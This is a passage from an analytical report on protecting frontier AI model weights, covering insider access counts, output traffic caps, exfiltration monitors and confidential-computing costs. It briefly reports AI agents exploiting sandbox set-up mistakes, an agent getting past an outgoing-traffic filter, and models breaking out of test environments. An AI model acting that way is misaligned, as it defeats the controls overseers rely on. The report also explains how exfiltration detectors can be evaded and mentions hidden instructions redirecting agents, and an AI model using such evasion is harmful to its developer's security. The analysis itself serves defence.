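That recovers the block exactly, apart from rounding errors, and the same method works on the next block. Free access to activations is therefore close to read access to the weights. A reviewed function could return only conclusions, such as which internal features respond to a sentence, but researchers could then ask only the questions its author had anticipated. Researchers could instead run their analysis where the weights are kept. RAND's isolated room preserves their freedom but keeps most of them out, while Thiergart and colleagues would let code in only after it had been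 tested and signed. Either way, researchers could develop methods on smaller models and use the protected one for confirmation, but they might miss something that appears only in the largest models.

Even if interfaces replaced all other direct access to the weights, the people who run the machines could still reach them. Someone with full administrator rights on an ordinary server can read the weights in its memory, whatever interface the researchers use. RAND therefore counts changes to any code or settings that affect the system's security as sensitive interactions, along with direct access to the weights.

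Constant use sets a minimum number of people who need access to the weights. Suppose a cluster needs a specialist in storage, another in networks and a third in accelerators at all hours. Filling one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for holidays, so three posts take 15. A two-person rule doubles that to 30. A total in the low tens is therefore just about possible for one cluster, but not for a company with a separate team at each of ten sites. Some repairs need no access to the weights, since operators can move the work to another server and wipe the faulty one before a technician touches it. A vault has no such minimum, because stored plutonium doesn't need repairs at all hours.

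### The price of restricting staff

Restricting access to the weights may hurt a company more by slowing its research than by adding to its spending on security equipment. *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, sets out this argument in detail before rejecting its conclusion. Brundage points out that if fewer employees can reach the weights, some will find it harder to contribute, and that dividing up information leaves fewer people examining each problem. He believed that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main contest. A company could not accept its research slowing by half or its researchers leaving for a rival. He also thought it unrealistic to require security clearances for everyone, because so many essential staff are not citizens.

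Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team, guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that protection against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget and leave careful companies at a disadvantage. He said the figure was not well calibrated. It covers security of every kind, so it does not isolate the cost of reducing access to the weights.

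Brundage replies that almost no use of AI, even by the companies' own researchers, requires direct access to the weights. He proposes that several parties approve any transfer of weights out of the data centre, with stricter controls for more sensitive models. Governments and charities could pay for shared, well-documented software that lets staff query and fine-tune models without copying them, so companies would not each have to build their own.

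Brundage also anticipates the objection that nuclear weapons are easy to guard because nobody is using them. He replies that military planners must keep them available at all times and have spent billions of dollars reconciling that with security. But a warhead can be available for decades without anyone opening it, whereas a computer has to read a model's weights whenever the model runs. The comparison supports Brundage's case for controlling who may use a protected object, but it is less useful for understanding how to protect the object's contents during use.

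His reply is more convincing for weights than for ideas. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply RAND's security levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. Unlike weights, know-how is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so protecting it means dividing up staff and information. They expect security at the two highest levels to conflict with productivity more for know-how than for weights. Much of the loss Brundage describes, such as fewer people looking at each problem, comes from restricting ideas. A company can let a researcher read every design document without letting her copy the weights.

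### What the developers say they do

Meta said in 2023 that it would limit access to its unreleased frontier weights to people whose jobs required it, according to VentureBeat. Neither that commitment nor the other companies' later statements include a number.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a level in Anthropic's own policy and differs from RAND's SL3. The company adopted the measures as a precaution, before it had decided whether the model needed them. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls, including two-party approval for access to the weights and a rule that staff computers may run only approved programs. The controls mainly targeted sophisticated attackers without state backing.

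Anthropic's policy at the time also distinguished "sophisticated insiders" from other employees. These insiders had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access. The ASL-3 security standard did not have to stop them. Their number therefore matters more, because the standard offered the least protection against the employees who could most easily take the weights. Anthropic did not say how many there were.

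*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, describes a wider security effort that began in early April. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model had become a worthwhile target for serious attackers. It reduced the number of "human and automated accounts" with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their previous work.

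The effort is evidence that a large developer can cut access while it continues to train and sell models. It also shows that more accounts had standing access than the company later thought necessary. But Anthropic did not say how many accounts had standing access before or after, so the number could have fallen from 2,000 to 1,500 or from 200 to 20. The company does not claim to have finished, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing theft of its models among the areas in which it must "quickly and dramatically improve".

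In an October 2023 statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that it did not distribute its unreleased weights to any organisation but Microsoft, and gave others access through its API. The statement did not cover access by individual people. In 2024 OpenAI added that access to storage holding its sensitive research models required approval from more than one party. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends one of RAND's security levels for each dangerous capability that a model might reach. The level indicates how strong an attacker the company wants to stop, but not how many of its staff can read the weights.

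RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, could make such statements easier to compare. It adapts 262 controls from a catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes for government systems. The controls are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and they cover 31 attack methods that RAND considered highly feasible. RAND designed them so that companies could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months.

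That schedule is some evidence that tight control of insiders is feasible, but it is a design goal rather than a record of a company doing it, and it does not cover defence against the most capable states. Anthropic's 100 controls and RAND's 262 are also not directly comparable, since one organisation may count as a single control what another counts as five.

### AI agents as holders of access

Counting employees is no longer enough, because AI agents now do much of the work near the weights. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into the company's production systems. Anthropic cited the scale of its internal agent use as a reason for the April effort, since older access controls had not been built for it.

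An agent that only sends requests to a model has the same access as a customer. An agent that runs commands on a research machine has whatever access its account permits, so if it works under an engineer's account, it can read everything the engineer can. An engineer who starts 20 such agents has added 20 programs with that access without hiring anyone. The count should therefore include both human and automated accounts, as Anthropic's phrase does.

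Agents are easier to control than people in some respects. A company can record everything an agent does and give it permissions that expire in minutes, and an agent cannot carry a drive out of the building. But agents try things that staff might not. When Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal tests, it found that its models had taken advantage of various mistakes in the set-up of isolated environments, though none led to a breach of outside systems. An employee might overlook a badly set permission on a weights file or report it, but a company cannot assume that an agent would do either. An outsider may also be able to direct an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads.

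Agents also make two of RAND's rules harder to apply, because RAND wrote them for people. RAND based its example of an output limit, 400 kilobytes an hour, on how fast a person reads. An agent can take in 100,000 tokens, or roughly 400 kilobytes of text, in well under an hour, so agents doing legitimate work would need a much higher limit. The other rule requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy reviews it, both may have the same blind spot, and an attack that misleads the first may mislead the second. Automated review is useful as an extra check, but the two approvals should still come from people, who now have far more code to read.

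A company could avoid most of these problems by giving agents no read access to the weights. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes this approach to free experimentation, allowing it only outside the enclaves. The restriction on read access would be hard to maintain if agents came to do most of the debugging and performance work, because a few of those tasks require reading the real weights.

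### When outsiders held the weights

The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA language models shows what can happen when a developer gives read access to people it does not employ. Meta announced the models that February and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on an ordinary laptop drive.

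In the second leak, a model of unknown origin appeared on Hugging Face's website in January 2024, and people noticed how well it performed. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of the company's older models. Nobody had to break in for either leak, because the developer had already handed over a readable copy.

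Neither company guarded these weights as closely as a frontier developer guards its best model today. Mistral had distributed the leaked model fairly freely, and Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor a few months after the leak. The cases are therefore poor evidence about a company that requires two approvals for each access. They are more useful for deciding whom to count as having access, because once the weights had gone out, staff and students at every institution that had received them could read them, and neither developer could supervise those people. RAND's SL3 rules would have prevented both leaks by letting recipients use the models without receiving copies.

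The same issue arises on a smaller scale with cloud partners. In 2023, OpenAI named one outside holder of its weights. Since then it has delivered o3 to Los Alamos and offered GPT-6 Astra through Amazon as well as Microsoft. These recipients are far better guarded than a university server was in 2023, but OpenAI's staff list would not show how many of the recipients' administrators can reach the weights.

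### What would settle it

Developers could resolve much of the dispute by publishing, for each of their most capable models, how many people can read the weights and how many can change the code or settings of a system that reads them. They would also need to count automated accounts with either kind of access and give the same figures for partners that hold copies. The most useful figure would be the highest count on any day in the past quarter, because a company could lower a single-day count by removing permissions just beforehand. Totals would help an attacker much less than names would, and a company still worried about attackers could publish ranges.

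Outsiders would have to check the figures, as government inspectors check nuclear operators. RAND has studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, with AI companies in mind. An auditor could compare the published totals with the permission records and access logs, then test whether a sample of accounts not on the list can open the weights file. Programs are harder to check, because one whose account looks harmless may be able to start another with more access.

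If several successful companies gave only a few people direct access, that would show that a small group is feasible, but not that it is necessary. Whether it is necessary depends on what insiders can do with each kind of access. RAND's 2024 rules for SL3 already call for giving outside testers employee credentials and having them try to steal the weights. A company could run that test separately with the access given to staff who can use only reviewed functions, staff whose output is limited, and administrators, and publish how far the testers got. If testers with only reviewed functions repeatedly failed, there would be little reason to cap the number of researchers who use those functions, and the caps could focus on administrators. Anthropic presumably has records of how quickly its researchers worked before and after it removed accounts this spring, and those would be better evidence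 of how much removing access slows research than any estimate.

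## Whether traffic limits and monitoring can catch a copy leaving

Copying model weights doesn't leave a shortage as stealing uranium does, so the company has to detect the copy as it leaves. On a server in constant use, that means distinguishing it from the replies sent to paying customers.

An outgoing traffic limit caps how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Monitoring checks the traffic within that limit for signs of theft. Both protect only the weights, so a customer can still copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

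### What a cap lets through

At SL3, RAND caps only the servers on which researchers run their own code next to the weights. Its example limits their total output each year to less than 1 per cent of the size of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, such as the one-byte version of the imaginary model, that is 10 gigabytes a year, so a thief who used the whole limit would need a century to copy the model. The server in RAND's example returns up to 400 kilobytes an hour, or 3.5 gigabytes a year, so the company could run two of them under the cap.

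RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month, for no more than 50 accounts. Together those accounts could take out

50 × 12 × 1 GB = 600 GB a year,

which is 60 times the 1 per cent cap. RAND offers both figures as illustrations, but a company could not adopt both for a model of this size. The quota does hold back a lone insider, who would need 83 years to copy the whole file. It is weaker against an intruder who takes over the server that counts the quotas, because he could use all 50 and finish in 20 months. To fit under the 1 per cent cap, each account could have only about 17 megabytes a month. That is still more than twice what a person could read in 160 working hours at the speed RAND assumes, so human researchers would lose little. AI agents would use it up much faster.

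At SL4, hardware limits how much data can leave over every outside connection, including links to the company's own offices. Cables that cannot carry more data would enforce the limit even if an intruder controlled the software. Filters restrict where data can go, not how much can leave, and are easier to get around. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on outgoing traffic.

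RAND's example for SL4 is 5 per cent of the weights a year, though it adds that setting the right figure needs more research. For the 1-terabyte model that is 50 gigabytes a year, or

50 billion bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.6 KB a second.

At about four bytes of text per token, the whole data centre could send out 400 tokens a second.

### Smaller files and several sites

These sums assume that the thief takes the full 1-terabyte file, but a smaller one would do. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will take only four bits of each weight, which halves the file to 500 gigabytes. In a mixture-of-experts model, a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore recommends treating the file as at least ten times smaller, and preferably smaller still. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) supports the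 wider margin. It reports compressing a small open model about 16 times with little loss and estimates that up to 100 times may be possible.

A company with several sites has a separate output allowance for each. RAND lets a company keep a copy of the weights in each of a number of protected setups, and it describes the SL4 cap as applying to the connections of one setup. An intruder with access to ten sites could take a different tenth of the file from each. The table shows how long it would take to steal a complete copy using all of the permitted output. The 100-gigabyte figure is RAND's cautious estimate of the useful size.

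| Permitted output | Total a year | 1 TB file | 500 GB file | 100 GB file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 cap of 1% a year | 10 GB | 100 years | 50 years | 10 years |
| One researcher's quota | 12 GB | 83 years | 42 years | 8 years |
| SL4 cap of 5%, one site | 50 GB | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| SL4 cap of 5%, ten sites | 500 GB | 2 years | 1 year | 2.4 months |
| 50 researchers' quotas | 600 GB | 20 months | 10 months | 2 months |

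A company that wanted to keep the SL4 margin against the 100-gigabyte file could send 5 gigabytes a year from all its sites combined. With ten sites, each could send 16 bytes, or four tokens, a second.

How long traffic limits need to delay a theft depends on why the company is protecting the weights. A model loses much of its commercial value once better ones are on sale, so a theft that takes five years may not be worth the effort to a rival. If the worry is that the model can help someone make a weapon, its age matters much less, and the weights are more like plutonium, which is still dangerous decades after someone steals it.

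### The dispute over rate limits

RAND reports a heated debate among its experts about how effective these caps are and how much they hinder legitimate work. Some called caps an incredibly useful tool that companies could adopt without significantly limiting that work. Others said caps are ineffective and cannot be imposed without severely harming it. RAND does not give either side's reasons or identify its members. Judging by the sums, much seems to depend on the system each expert had in mind.

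On a research server, the optimists have the better case, because people can read only so much text and a cap far above reading speed would still make copying the weights take decades. Their case is weaker for a public service, which sends out far more text. If each of the imaginary company's 1,250 servers produces 5,000 tokens a second, the company sends out 25 megabytes of text a second, nearly 16,000 times the SL4 cap. At that rate, it sends as much data as the 1-terabyte weight file every 11 hours. A single server at full speed would send 12 times what the cap allows.

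Real traffic figures are scarce. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put the data flowing in and out of a provider's data centres at "often hundreds of gigabytes per day". The figure comes from RAND's 2024 report, so it is probably too low for a large company now. A company that sent out only 100 gigabytes a day would still use up two years' worth of the SL4 allowance each day.

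Restricting the customer list does not bring traffic under the cap. Anthropic's usage credits for Project Glasswing might keep thirteen servers busy for a year, and those servers would send about 160 times the cap. Internal use helps only if the work stays inside the boundary, as when agents write and test software on machines next to the model and only the finished code has to cross. If thousands of employees read the model's replies in an office across town, every reply counts toward the cap.

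Even where caps on network traffic are practical, they do nothing to stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and RAND warns that they protect small models poorly. They are still worth having, because an attacker in another country would much rather use the network than recruit someone to carry a drive.

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of several security measures released with Claude Opus 4. The controls restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments where the weights are kept. Anthropic presented them as more specific to protecting weights than most of the other measures, which it described as practices that security-conscious organisations already followed.

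Anthropic was selling Claude to the public at the time, so a cap like RAND's at SL4 can hardly have covered its customer traffic. Such a company could set a looser cap, just above what its business needs. If the imaginary company set its cap 10 per cent above its normal 25 megabytes a second, a thief could use the spare 2.5 megabytes a second to copy the 1-terabyte file in under five days, or the 100-gigabyte version in 11 hours. On an uncapped connection carrying 100 gigabits a second, the larger file would take 80 seconds. The loose cap leaves time for someone to respond, as a vault's walls do, if an alarm goes off early in the theft.

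### Sending less

A company could set a tighter traffic cap if its customers' answers took up less space. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) studied how far a language model's text can be compressed. A copy of a small language model on each side of the boundary predicts the next token, so the sender transmits less information when the prediction is better. With small add-ons trained for particular subjects, the text shrank to about a tenth of its original size without any loss.

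Once the limit on outgoing traffic is lowered to fit the compressed text, a thief can send only a tenth as much data as before, because model weights generally do not compress as well as text.

If the method compressed the imaginary company's text to a tenth of its size, the SL4 cap would allow 4,000 tokens a second, still less than one of the company's servers produces. The two copies of the small model must also make identical predictions, and a tiny difference between their calculations can garble the rest of a message.

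The same researchers tried a far stricter limit, in which the strong model sends no text. A weaker model outside the boundary drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the strong model returns ten bits. The weaker model then corrected 7 to 38 per cent of its mistakes on the harder tests that the strong model could pass. At ten bits per answer, the SL4 cap would cover about 110 million answers a day, enough for a large public service.

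That result makes the method look better than it is, for two reasons. The strong model was given the correct answer before it replied, which would not happen in normal use, and much of the gain came from the weaker model checking its own work. On one very difficult exam, the weaker model corrected 6.5 per cent of its mistakes by answering its own questions and 7.9 per cent with the stronger model's help. The tests covered mathematics, science and programming, where answers are right or wrong, but not open-ended writing. A company could use the method to offer a little of a dangerous model's ability without exposing much data, but customers would not get the model itself.

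### Telling a theft from a normal day

A public service cannot operate under a tight traffic cap, so it has to rely more on monitoring. RAND recommends that companies at SL3 look for sudden rises in traffic, unreadable output, long connections and unusual numbers of connections, both for each user and across all users. The cross-user check matters because a thief can spread the copying over many accounts.

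Constant use makes such alarms hard to interpret. Suppose that, besides its 456,000 server loads a year, the imaginary company does 20 fine-tuning runs of 50,000 transfers each, for a total of N = 1,456,000 routine movements. A detector catches a real theft with probability d = 0.99 and wrongly flags a harmless movement with probability f = 0.001. If one theft happens in the year, the share of alarms that are real is

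d ÷ (d + f × N) = 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 1,456) ≈ 1 in 1,470.

The detector correctly clears 99.9 per cent of harmless movements but still raises four false alarms a day. One analyst could investigate them all at an hour each. The danger is that the analyst will have dismissed hundreds of false alarms before the real one. If thefts happen once in 20 years rather than once a year, the odds that a given alarm is real are 20 times lower.

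The company's scheduling program orders nearly every load, so a monitor can ignore any load that matches an order. If only one in 100,000 lacked a match, staff would have about 15 a year to investigate. RAND proposes something similar for SL4, where every communication must fit one of a few well-understood patterns and anything else raises an alert. An intruder who controls the scheduler could still issue a false order. To protect the logs from tampering, RAND proposes sending them over one-way hardware links to a separate network, where nobody on the first network can edit them.

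RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee uses and raising an alarm if anyone opens it. Any activity around the decoy is suspicious, as it would be around a locked vault, but the decoy works only if the thief finds it before the real file. RAND notes that many experts think decoys are ineffective.

The uncertainty in a nuclear plant's inventory difference comes from measurement, but the company's comes from not knowing how many bytes to expect. Suppose the company's normal 2.2 terabytes a day varies by 5 per cent, or 108 gigabytes, as customers come and go. With the same alarm settings, the formula for the reprocessing plant gives

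3.29 × 108 GB ≈ 355 GB a day.

That is more than three copies of the 100-gigabyte file. A thief who took 5 gigabytes a day would finish in 20 days, and the chance of an alarm on each day would be about 5.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on a day without theft. Like the plant's accountants, the company would be much better at noticing a sudden loss than a slow one.

Unlike the plant, the company can log each reply and compare the bytes that left with the bytes it meant to send. The difference should be small and steady, so 5 unexplained gigabytes would stand out. To avoid detection, a thief would have to hide the weights inside the replies.

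### Checking that a reply is the model's own

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server uses a random number to pick one. If the company records the seed, which is the starting value for those random numbers, another server can repeat the calculation and should get the same reply. If an intruder has altered the wording to carry hidden data, the two replies will differ.

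Rinberg and colleagues' 2025 system looks for hidden data by repeating the calculations behind a model's replies. The company logs each prompt, reply and seed, and an isolated server that the attacker does not control repeats a random sample. The sample has to be unpredictable, or the attacker could hide data only in replies that nobody will check. Repeating the calculation does not always give the same reply, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, which can change the choice when two tokens are almost tied. The system therefore estimates how likely an honest server would have been to pick each token and flags the implausible ones.

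On one open model with 30 billion weights, they report, an intruder who wanted to avoid the flags could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic for hidden data. In their example of a 1-terabyte model and 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, a theft would take over 200 days instead of about one. Those extra days are useful if each brings some chance of discovery. In the simple model that Brown and colleagues use, a thief who faces a chance p of detection each day succeeds over T days with probability

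(1 − p)^T.

If monitoring has a 2 per cent chance of detecting a theft on any given day, a one-day theft succeeds 98 per cent of the time and a 200-day theft about 2 per cent of the time. Traffic limits and monitoring therefore depend on each other, as walls and guards do at a nuclear site.

The paper is less clear about its false-alarm rate, which the abstract gives as below one in 100 and the list of contributions gives as one in 10,000. Because the rule judges each token separately, a 1,000-token reply from an honest server would contain about ten flagged tokens at the higher rate. At the lower rate, about one such reply in ten would contain a flagged token.

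Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, repeated honest replies from four open models and found that between 41 and 87 per cent contained at least one token that did not match. They then tested the 2025 rule. The earlier paper does not specify how to combine results over time, so they set the alarm to go off at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. With this setting, the rule raised a false alarm on at least 98 per cent of harmless runs of 250 replies and missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed.

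Their own test keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each reply, the program multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it does not, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ is a stake that the program sets from earlier replies. With q at 0.1 and λ at 2, a suspicious reply multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8. Six suspicious replies in a row would take the score past 200, which sets off the alarm, but an occasional one would not. The program actually averages seven such scores, which define "suspicious" more or less strictly.

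This design addresses the base-rate problem. An ordinary detector with a fixed error rate will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, but this design keeps the chance of ever raising one below 1 per cent. The guarantee holds only while the model, the machines and the kinds of prompt remain like those on which the company calibrated the test, and a commercial service changes all three often.

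The test detected every simulated intruder who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. An intruder who knew the seed could hide data where honest mismatches are common, and was much harder to detect. On one model, the test never detected this intruder within 250 replies, even at a leak of 0.03 bits per token. At the imaginary company's rate of 6.25 million tokens a second, that would leak 24 kilobytes a second, enough to send the 100-gigabyte file in seven weeks. Since an unchecked leak could in principle use the whole 25 megabytes a second, checking would reduce the traffic available to a thief about a thousandfold, to around 15 times the SL4 cap.

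Seven weeks is also a worst case, because the intruder would need to control every server and receive every reply. Replies go to customers, so a thief who cannot intercept traffic outside the company gets only those sent to his own accounts. If those accounts received 1 per cent of the company's traffic, the theft would take 13 years. RAND also suggests capping the speed of each set of credentials at SL3. At its example of 100 tokens a second, one account would need 79 years to receive a terabyte of text.

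The evidence for output checking is still narrow. The largest model in either paper had about 32 billion weights, compared with the imaginary model's trillion. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers, so neither independently confirms the other. Both assume that the checking server is honest and that the intruder has no other way to get the weights out. For example, the 2025 paper excludes physical theft and signals hidden in the timing of messages.

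Checking replies also requires more copies of the weights. Recomputing a finished reply is three to ten times faster than writing it, so a company that checked every reply from 1,250 servers would need 125 to 417 more servers, or fewer if it checked only a sample. The extra servers are easier to defend than the originals because they send out only alerts, but each holds a complete copy of the weights.

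### The record of known thefts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, identified no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The leaks at Meta and Mistral are consistent with this finding because people who had lawfully received the weights passed them on. In the best-known security incidents of 2026, outsiders used a model through a contractor's access and models broke out of their test environments, but the companies did not report losing a copy of the weights.

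The lack of publicly known thefts is more reassuring if thefts usually become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a theft has already happened. Hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 2 per cent if nine in ten thefts become public, but only to about 18 per cent if one in ten do.

The lack of public reports of stolen weights is probably better evidence against theft by some groups than by others. Criminals seeking a ransom would have to contact the company, and activists would want to publish the weights, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that neither has stolen a leading model. An intelligence service would have good reason to keep the theft secret and use its copy privately. The company might never find out, or it might tell the police but not the public.

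Stolen nuclear material is at least a physical object that can be found. Smirnov's plant did not know that its uranium was missing, but the police found it when they arrested him for other reasons. A stolen weights file can stay on a thief's computers, where no border guard or radiation detector will find it. Brown and colleagues recommend a partial substitute, a hidden mark in the weights that would let the owner recognise a stolen copy and trace where it came from. They found that the marks needed few resources and were reasonably robust. A mark would prove the theft only after somebody got hold of the copy, so it would do little against a thief who never shares it.

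## Whether hardware can protect weights while they run

Traffic limits and monitoring matter most once an intruder can read the weights. A company would depend on them less if its servers could run a model without letting anyone, even its own administrators, read the weights in memory. Encrypting stored files does not protect weights in use, because an ordinary chip can only multiply numbers in plaintext. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large model.

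Confidential computing is meant to prevent the operator from accessing unencrypted weights. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed about staff numbers and traffic caps but overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step towards protecting weights.

### How a protected server receives the weights

When a developer runs its model in another company's data centre, the host normally controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines. The host can usually use it to read everything in those machines' memory. With confidential computing, the server's main processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has.

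The protected area must also include the accelerator, because the model runs there. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used accelerator, records the software it loads at startup and then opens a secure session with the virtual machine, according to NVIDIA. From then on, the processor and the accelerator encrypt the commands and data that pass between them. In newer servers, the accelerators also encrypt the traffic they send each other.

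The developer, who may be on another continent, needs evidence that all this has happened, which attestation provides. The processor and the accelerator each produce a signed report containing fingerprints of the software they have loaded. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the accelerator signs with a private key that is fused into the chip at the factory and that no software can read. A verification service compares the fingerprints with approved ones. The developer's key system sends the virtual machine the key to the weights only if they match. Otherwise, the host has only an encrypted file. The check usually happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual answers.

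Fewer people can reach the weights when they run in a virtual machine that the server's administrators cannot read. The people to watch are then those who can approve new software or change the rules for releasing keys. They do this perhaps a few times a week, which is rare enough to apply the two-person rule each time.

### Whether current products meet RAND's conditions

RAND warned that confidential computing protects weights only if the company sets it up for that purpose. It called for a protected area that resists physical attack, which no accelerator had in 2024. It also said the key that encrypts the weights must be created inside that area and never leave it, and that the area must run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing but answers.

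Products from 2025 and 2026 offer partial protection. In the arrangement NVIDIA describes, the chip's signing key never leaves the chip, but the key to the weights comes from outside. Anyone who stole the weights key from the developer's key system could decrypt any copy of the file encrypted with it. In a stricter design, each server would create its own key and receive weights encrypted for that server alone. Unless servers could keep their keys through a restart, another machine would have to hold the unencrypted weights and encrypt them again for each load. The imaginary company's servers load the weights about 456,000 times a year, so that machine would also be in constant use.

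The condition on code depends mostly on the developer. Attestation shows which software a machine has loaded, but not whether the software is safe. NVIDIA's product page for confidential computing advertises that companies can move any model into a protected area without changing their code, which means the model's usual software runs there too. NVIDIA's own speed test ran a complete Ubuntu operating system and a standard serving program inside the protected machine. RAND doubted that popular machine-learning software would pass a strict review, because it depends on so many other packages. A customer's request that exploited a flaw in this software could let an attacker take over the protected machine from the inside, and the attestation report from start-up would not show it.

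Physical protection is the condition furthest from being met. RAND also wanted an audit of the source code of all hardware in use, and named accelerators and network cards as particularly large gaps.

### The cost in speed

Encryption takes time, and a developer that lost a third of its capacity to it would probably leave it off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same machine with protection on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tests an older chip. It reports throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, calculated as a share of the slower, protected speed. The table gives all losses as a share of normal speed.

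| Test | Chips | Model size (weights) | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | 7 billion | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | 30 billion | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | 1 B200 | 8 billion | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | 1 B200 | 72 billion | 0–6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | 4 B200 | 229 billion | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | 8 B200 | 229 billion | about 3% |
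| NVIDIA, adapted software | B300 system | 397 billion | 1–7.5% |

The range is wide because protection adds little to the calculations themselves. It slows the traffic around them. Each time the processor sends the accelerator a command, encryption adds about 12 microseconds. The extra time for each step, in which the model writes one token for every customer it is serving at once, is therefore

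extra time = number of commands × 12 microseconds.

In one test, a model with 9 billion weights needed about 185 commands a step. The formula gives an added delay of 2.2 milliseconds, and Asad and Grunseid measured 2.28, on a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the commands together removes most of this delay. The 34 to 39 per cent loss had a related cause. The accelerator stood idle with protection on while the server copied out each new token, and a change to the serving software fixed this.

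Encrypted links between accelerators carry 10 to 18 per cent less data, and software cannot remove this loss. How much it slows a service depends on how much data the chips exchange. The 229-billion-weight model lost half as much speed on four chips as on eight, and the four chips still delivered 94 per cent of the eight chips' output. The slowdown also shrank with longer answers, from 14 per cent at 256 tokens to about 1 per cent at 2,048, because the chips exchange most of their data while reading the question.

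A 3 per cent loss would mean 39 extra servers for the imaginary company, on top of its 1,250. At $2 an hour for each accelerator, they would cost about $5.5 million a year. A 15 per cent loss would mean 221 extra servers and $31 million a year. Either cost is small for a company that earns billions of dollars a month, so cost is a weak reason not to serve a model this way.

The lowest figures come from interested parties. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work at a firm called Confidential.ai. But they used newer chips and better-adapted software than Wang and colleagues, which would explain much of the difference. Neither study tested whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assume it is secure and measure only its effect on performance, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with one security feature, Secure Boot, switched off.

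### From one server to a cluster

All of these tests ran on a single server or a single chip. This limitation matters less for serving customers than for training. The one-byte version of the imaginary model fits on one eight-accelerator server, but a frontier training run would use thousands of such servers, which would have to exchange results over a network. Asad and Grunseid trained two models of 41 and 43 billion weights on eight chips, and each step took 11 to 13 per cent longer with protection on. A more compact number format increased the slowdown on the 41-billion model to 24 per cent.

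The B200's protected mode stops network cards from reading and writing the accelerator's memory directly, which is the usual shortcut for moving data between accelerators in different servers. Data must instead go from the accelerator to its server's processor, then to the other server's processor and on to the other accelerator, using the slow encrypted channel at each end. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown. The longer route would also affect services that use one group of servers to read questions and another to write answers, since the first group has to pass its intermediate results to the second. An emerging standard would let network cards join the protected area, but the hardware they tested did not yet support it.

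The slow channel also makes loading weights slower. Each accelerator in the imaginary company's servers holds about 125 gigabytes of weights. Loading them takes about 2.4 seconds at the normal speed Asad and Grunseid measured, and 12 to 36 seconds with protection on, depending on which of their measurements applies. The difference is negligible for a server that loads weights once a day, but a reinforcement learning run that loads new weights a thousand times would take roughly three to nine hours longer, not counting any network delay.

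NVIDIA's newest design, Vera Rubin, extends the protected area to 72 accelerators and 36 processors in one rack. The company promises nearly the speed of unprotected chips, though its product page gives no measurements for the rack. But according to *Google Nvidia Extend AI Partnership With Massive Infrastructure Expansion*, a trade press report, Google Cloud can now connect 80,000 accelerators at one site using the Rubin design. That would be about 1,100 protected racks, and each would have to send the others proof that it is secure before they exchanged pieces of the model. Gekker and colleagues say the industry has no common format for such proofs across different makers' chips.

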